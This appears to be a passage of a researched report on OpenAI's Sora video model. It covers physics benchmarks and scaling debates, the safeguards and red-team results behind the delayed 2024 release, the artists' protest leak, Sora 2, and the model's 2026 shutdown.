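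Scaling helped a great deal inside and between familiar cases but hardly at all beyond them. Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone would not uncover physical laws, "despite its role in Sora's broader success". If Sora learned in the same way, its videos should look right in common situations and go wrong in rare ones. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and the largest was only about 20 times the size of the smallest, so the results can't rule out a change at far greater scale. But they undermine the assumption that more of the same training must eventually teach a model physical laws.

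Meng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Towards World Simulator*. They tested existing video generators with prompts covering many physical laws and found that neither larger models nor better prompts were enough to overcome the failures, particularly in scenes with complex motion.

### Comparing Sora with filmed experiments

In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Motamed, Culp and colleagues built a benchmark called Physics-IQ from real footage. They filmed 66 physical experiments twice from each of three angles, producing 396 videos. In one experiment, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. In another, somebody lowers a burning match into water. They published the paper at the computer vision conference WACV in March 2026.

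Each model had to generate the next five seconds of an experiment. Some models could take up to three seconds of video as input, but Sora took one frame and a text description. A program then marked where the picture changed in the real and generated videos and measured the overlap, meaning the area that changed in both divided by the area that changed in either. In simplified notation, the score is

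⅓(S/S₀ + T/T₀ + W/W₀) − (E − E₀)

S measures the overlap in where things moved, T in where and when they moved, and W in where and how much they moved. E is the average squared difference between pixels. The values marked 0 come from comparing the two real takes of the same experiment, so a score of 100 per cent means a generated video matches the first take as closely as the second take does.

The best model, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 per cent. Sora scored 10.0, the lowest of the eight entries, yet its videos looked the most real. When the researchers showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video and asked which was generated, it was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 74.8 per cent for Runway Gen 3, the next most realistic model.

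The contrast supports LeCun's point that realism is a poor guide to physical accuracy. Every frame of one Runway Gen 3 clip looks good, but when a match touches water, a candle appears from nowhere, in place to be lit.

But the score of 10.0 reflects Sora's failure to follow camera instructions as well as what it had learned about physics. The prompt asked for a fixed camera, yet Sora often cut to another shot, which changes the whole picture at once. Sora matched where things moved about as well as Pika and VideoPoet working from a single frame did, and lost most on timing and pixel error. Motamed and colleagues expected the score to rise substantially if a later version followed the camera instruction. The model tested also may not have been the one from February 2024, since OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) introduced a faster version, Sora Turbo, the month before the paper appeared.

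### What stronger models have changed

When OpenAI released the second Sora in September 2025, its announcement, *Sora 2 is here* (2025), described the February 2024 model as "in many ways the GPT‑1 moment for video". GPT-1 was OpenAI's 2018 language model, an early sign that the method worked but very weak by later standards. With this comparison, OpenAI kept its claim that object permanence had emerged from scale but conceded that the first Sora was far from a general simulator.

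When OpenAI announced Sora 2, it described a fault in earlier video models much as Marcus had. It wrote that those models would deform reality to fulfil a prompt, so if a basketball player missed, the ball might "spontaneously teleport to the hoop". In Sora 2, it said, the ball would bounce off the backboard. The company called the new model "validation" that further scaling would bring it closer to simulating reality. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much larger the model or its training run was, so readers can't separate the effect of scale from that of other improvements.

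At first, outside testing seemed to support the claim. In October 2025, Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the Physics-IQ benchmark, up from the first Sora's 10.0. But when Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) retested Sora 2 with the same prompts in April 2026 for *Physics-IQ Verified*, it averaged 12.7. A December run had scored 13.5. The researchers did not explain the drop, but OpenAI may have changed the model or the software around it. Clearer prompts doubled the April score to 25.3, largely because they stopped the camera from moving. Because Sora 2's scores vary this much, its improvement over the first Sora is weak evidence that scaling taught the model more physics.

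Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark itself. Of its 198 prompts, 69 were unclear. One described a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck but didn't give the ball's speed. Fifty-nine videos, some of which also had unclear prompts, contained movement unrelated to the experiment. The team corrected these problems, changed the scoring so that every video counted equally, and tested six models, each working from one image and a text prompt.

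| Model | Original benchmark | Corrected benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

All six models still scored far below 100 on the corrected benchmark. Size didn't predict rank, as HunyuanVideo 1.5, with 8.3 billion parameters, scored higher than Cosmos 3 Nano, with 16 billion. Different companies trained these models on different data, so this doesn't refute the claim that scaling helps.

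The highest score Rädsch and colleagues found for the original benchmark was 62.6, from a method that uses a latent world model, the kind of abstract predictor LeCun favours, to guide a video generator while it runs. This suggests that the two approaches can work together, and that choosing better among possible videos can improve physical accuracy without a larger generator.

The best case for general progress comes from Google DeepMind's Veo 3, which the table does not include. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 18,384 videos to see what the model could do without training for the task. In one task, they gave it a picture of a maze and told it to slide a red circle to the exit without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 5×5 mazes within ten attempts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, announced about five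 months earlier.

Veo 3 also produced plausible videos of buoyancy, air resistance and burning, but Wiedemer and colleagues presented these as examples and left precise measurement to other benchmarks. The model did worse than chance on visual puzzles that required reflecting or rotating a shape. Veo 3's improvement over Veo 2 fits OpenAI's prediction that video models would keep gaining abilities, but the study does not establish that scale caused the improvement, because it does not compare the two models' size or training compute.

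*Thinking in Video* (Zhang, Yang et al., July 2026) tested whether video generators could both show the consequence of an event and identify its cause. Open models generated plausible motion but scored close to zero on the questions about causes. Advanced closed models did better, but their answers often didn't match their videos. Models that generate sound gave the right causal explanation more reliably in speech than in video. This supports Millière's caution, since a model's videos may understate or overstate what it has learned.

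Predicting the results of chosen actions needs a different kind of model from the Sora that OpenAI showed in 2024. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes current video generators as "stateless" because, unlike a classic world model, they keep no separate, continually updated record of the scene. The paper recommends testing whether objects persist and causes have the right effects, instead of how good the video looks.

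Some developers have since added actions to video models. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that process and generate both video and sequences of actions. NVIDIA reports that RoboArena, which compares robot-control systems, ranked a further-trained version best at choosing a robot's actions. These models are much closer to what roboticists mean by a world simulator than anything in the Sora announcement. But because they also handle actions, their success doesn't show that scaling up video training alone would have achieved the same result.

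## Why the public could not use Sora and what the delay produced

Outsiders could test few of these claims in February 2024 because OpenAI let almost nobody use Sora. On the landing page, OpenAI announced access for red teamers, who would test the model for harms, and for "a number of" visual artists, designers and filmmakers, who would advise on making it useful for their work. The company gave no release date, and there was no waiting list on 16 February, according to *Introducing Sora, our text-to-video model*, a post on its developer forum.

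### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would take "several important safety steps" before putting Sora into a product. It said it was showing the model before releasing it to get feedback from outside the company and to give the public "a sense of what AI capabilities are on the ...".

OpenAI described four safeguards. A text classifier would reject prompts asking for extreme violence, sexual content, hateful imagery, celebrities' likenesses or other people's intellectual property. Image classifiers would check the frames of each finished video before the user saw it. To help viewers recognise Sora's videos, OpenAI was also building a tool to detect them and planned to attach C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file comes from.

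On the same page, OpenAI wrote that it could not predict every way people would abuse Sora, and that learning from "real-world use" was therefore critical to safety. This is an argument for releasing the model, since a few hundred testers will think of fewer uses than a million customers. OpenAI presented the restriction from the start as a stage before release, and never said Sora was too dangerous to sell.

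### How much harm could Sora do?

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on detecting deepfakes, was enthusiastic about Sora. But he warned in Scientific American that such tools could amplify deepfake pornography and political propaganda. People who made fake videos at the time had to use AI to alter real footage, which a text-to-video model would make unnecessary.

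Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert at the University at Buffalo, and his colleagues tried existing detection software on Sora's clips, and it did only slightly better than chance. The magazine gave no figures for the test. Lyu worried most about people who absorb a short clip while scrolling, without studying it. Detection software often fails on videos from an unfamiliar generator. Developers can retrain it on new examples, but while Sora was closed they had only the clips that OpenAI and its artists had published. Restricting access to keep Sora from propagandists therefore probably also slowed work on detection.

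Oren Etzioni, an AI expert at the University of Washington, was "absolutely terrified that this kind of thing will sway a narrowly contested election", according to a New York Times quote republished by Newser. Irene Pasquetto, who researches misinformation at the University of Maryland, was less alarmed, telling Scientific American that Sora did not pose a new problem in itself because people could already start a conspiracy theory by posting a real recording with the wrong caption. She also warned that overstating the danger adds to the hype around AI, since companies profit when people believe their models are powerful.

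Pasquetto and the others differ mainly over whether a shortage of convincing footage limits deception. If it does, Sora's ability to make footage on request matters a great deal, but if a false caption works just as well, Sora mostly adds volume. Sample clips could not settle this question. Farid and Lyu both thought OpenAI's planned safeguards were important but insufficient, because people find a way around each one.

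### What the testers found

In the system card, OpenAI reported that more than 300 early users in over 60 countries had made more than 500,000 requests over nine months. That is an average of roughly 1,700 requests each, though a few heavy users may have made many of them.

In early 2024, testers tried a version of Sora without the product's safeguards, but the card gives no separate results for that test. Red teamers in nine countries began testing the product itself in September, about seven months after the announcement, and were still testing it in December, the month of its release. They tested more than 15,000 generations and found gaps in the checks on uploaded media and finished videos. OpenAI says it used their findings to adjust its prompt filters, its lists of blocked terms and the thresholds at which its classifiers reject content.

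OpenAI published measurements for a few safeguards. In a test on about 500 synthetic prompts, its filter for deceptive election content caught 98.2 per cent of the prompts it was supposed to catch (its recall). Its precision was 88.8 per cent, so about one in nine of the prompts it flagged was acceptable. People determined to deceive voters may write prompts quite different from the synthetic ones.

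OpenAI tested another classifier, meant to keep real children out of uploaded images, on almost 5,000 pictures. It recognised 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children. It also wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults and 323 of 1,050 cartoons and other fictional images of children, which OpenAI had meant to allow. The company had chosen to block too much rather than too little. It acknowledged that such classifiers can underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, but did not break down its results by race.

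For nudity and suggestive content, the full set of checks stopped 97.6 per cent of about 200 prohibited samples. The checks on input alone stopped 97.3 per cent, so inspecting the finished videos added almost nothing in this test. OpenAI ran all these tests itself, on data that outsiders can't examine. It named persuasion as a potential risk of Sora but reported no experiment on whether the videos changed viewers' beliefs, so we can't tell from the card whether Etzioni's fear was justified.

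During testing, artists complained that a visible watermark got in the way of their work, so OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without it. The C2PA metadata would remain in the file, but the casual viewers Lyu was worried about are much less likely to inspect metadata than to notice a watermark. OpenAI also concluded that artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects than it allowed in ChatGPT.

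### The testers' protest

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists gave the public access to Sora without permission by posting a working connection to it on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They also posted an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". They had not obtained the model itself, which would have been a much more serious leak, as Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*. People used the connection to generate clips of up to ten seconds until it stopped working about three hours later.

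The artists wrote that OpenAI had lured them into "art washing", using their names to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. Futurism's *Sora Wounds* quotes their complaint that hundreds of people were doing "unpaid labor", finding bugs and giving feedback, for a company worth $150 billion. A competition would select a few to have their films screened, for what the letter called "minimal compensation". They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every output before they could share it.

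OpenAI paused access for all early users while it investigated. A spokesperson told Goldman that participation was voluntary and that artists didn't have to give feedback or use the tool. The spokesperson also said the company would keep supporting artists through grants and events. In PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024), the spokesperson Niko Felix says OpenAI was trying "to balance creativity with robust safety measures for broader use".

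Work can be both voluntary and unpaid, so this reply did not answer the complaint about labour. Two weeks later, OpenAI credited the early users' requests with improving the model's behaviour and its compliance with safety rules. The statement Goldman quoted also did not dispute the approval rule. Such a rule could prevent a tester from publishing a harmful clip from an unfinished system, but it also let OpenAI decide which of the artists' results the public saw. The films from the artist programme are therefore weaker evidence of how well Sora usually worked.

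Marc Rotenberg, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, called the leak "deeply ironic" because OpenAI's founders had meant its research to be open to all.

### What customers got in December

OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024 to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, and ChatGPT Pro, at $200. Users had to be at least 18, and people in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area had to wait. A Plus subscriber could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, a fairly low resolution, and no video could run longer than 20 seconds. In the release post, OpenAI warned that Sora "often generates unrealistic physics and struggles with complex actions over long durations".

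Three of the four safeguards arrived more or less as OpenAI had described them.

| Promised in February | Provided in December |
|---|---|
| Filter for prompts | Yes, and OpenAI also filtered uploads and rewrote prompts |
| Checks on the frames of each video | Yes, though some classifiers sampled the frames |
| Detector for Sora videos | A search tool for OpenAI's own investigators |
| C2PA metadata | Yes, on all videos |

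OpenAI had said it was building a detector but had not promised to release it to the public. A newsroom with a suspicious clip could not use the internal search tool, so it had to rely on the watermark and metadata, or on outside detectors like those that had not worked for Lyu.

OpenAI added some protections that it had not mentioned in February. Sora put a visible watermark on videos by default, and only a small group of testers could upload pictures or footage of people. OpenAI also removed public figures' names from prompts and rewrote prompts that asked for the style of a living artist. The likeness filters were imperfect, and TechCrunch was able to generate lookalikes of game streamers with Sora.

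Many people who had paid for access couldn't get in. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Sora doesn't feel like the game-changer it was supposed to be* quotes the technology commentator Ed Zitron as saying that OpenAI stopped accepting new Sora accounts within hours. The reviewer Marques Brownlee, who had been very impressed in February, found that a 20-second clip at 1080p took several minutes to generate and that an animal's front and back legs kept changing places. OpenAI had kept Sora from the public for almost ten months, and by then Runway, the Chinese company Kuaishou and others had released their own new video generators.

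### Why it took so long

OpenAI's executives gave several reasons for the wait. In March 2024, Murati said Sora would come out "definitely this year, but could be a few months", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Tease More Sora AI Videos That People are Calling 'Bananas'* (2024). Asked whether she was comfortable releasing it before the American elections in November, she said OpenAI would release nothing it did not "feel confident on when it comes to how it might affect global elections". *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) also quoted her as saying that the company had focused on capability first and would now look for ways to make Sora cheap and easy to use.

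In October, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, answered a question on Reddit about the delay. Digital Trends quotes him as saying the company needed "to perfect the model, get safety/impersonation/other things right, and scale compute".

Red teaming and building filters took real work, which supports safety as a cause of the delay. But this work doesn't explain the whole delay, because red teaming the product took only about three months. The election explanation fits the timing well. OpenAI released Sora five weeks after Americans voted on 5 November, and it had built a filter for election content. However, the timing would have been the same if OpenAI were simply late.

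There is more evidence that Sora was slow, expensive and unfinished. Bloomberg sent OpenAI four prompts soon after the announcement but got back only two videos, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack*. The company said its researchers were short of time. In one video, a parrot turned into a monkey. Peebles said that a user could "definitely" get a snack while waiting for a clip. Sora Turbo, the version OpenAI finally sold, was much faster than the February model, but the company still capped video length, rationed use and closed registration on the first day. Even without elections or the risk of misuse, OpenAI probably could not have served its subscribers with the February model.

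The desire for publicity better explains why OpenAI announced Sora early than why it released it late. The February announcement drew attention on the day Google unveiled a new Gemini model, and the artists' films kept people interested afterwards. But OpenAI gained no subscriptions from Sora while competitors caught up, so it had little reason to prolong the wait for publicity. The February demonstration also gave the public early notice, which was a legitimate aim.

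### Sora 2 and the closure

OpenAI announced Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and launched an iPhone app for it the same day, with a feed of short videos like TikTok's. Outsiders did not have a long wait with only samples to watch, as they had with the first Sora. The company had already moved towards this approach in December 2024, when it said it was releasing the first Sora to give society time to "co-develop norms and safeguards".

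The Sora 2 launch kept many of the earlier precautions and added others. OpenAI limited the first invitations and restricted images of realistic people and all video uploads. Unlike the first Sora, Sora 2 generated sound, and OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* says the filters also checked transcripts of it. People could decide who was allowed to use their likeness and withdraw permission later. OpenAI also introduced parental controls and hired more human moderators. The summary of the Sora 2 system card mentions "internal red teamers", whereas the first card gave figures for outside testers, but outsiders may have tested Sora 2 as well.

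OpenAI was less cautious about copyright with Sora 2 than it had been in February 2024, when it said its filter would reject prompts asking for other people's intellectual property. Sora 2 allowed copyrighted characters unless the owner objected, and users were soon making videos of Mario and Pikachu. Within days, Altman promised owners more control in *Sora update #1*, including the power to forbid any use of their characters. He wrote that with a product out, "we can do more than just theorize". OpenAI had made the same argument for learning from real-world use on the landing page, but this time film studios and other owners faced the consequences. Programs for removing Sora 2's watermark also appeared within about a week, much as Farid and Lyu had expected of any safeguard.

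OpenAI later kept only some of its February 2024 precautions. It still filtered prompts and limited early access, but it no longer spent months on outside testing between showing a model and launching it, and it weakened its protection of other people's characters.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. A spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) that the research team would continue working on world simulation for robotics. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

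Sora may return in another form. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that makes AI video for filmmakers. Its founders are the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa and Peebles, who had led the Sora project. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, which summarised the report in *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the start-up would adapt Sora and sell it as software or a service, and OpenAI would receive a stake in the start-up. They had not yet agreed whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, the trained numbers that the start-up would need to run Sora on its own.
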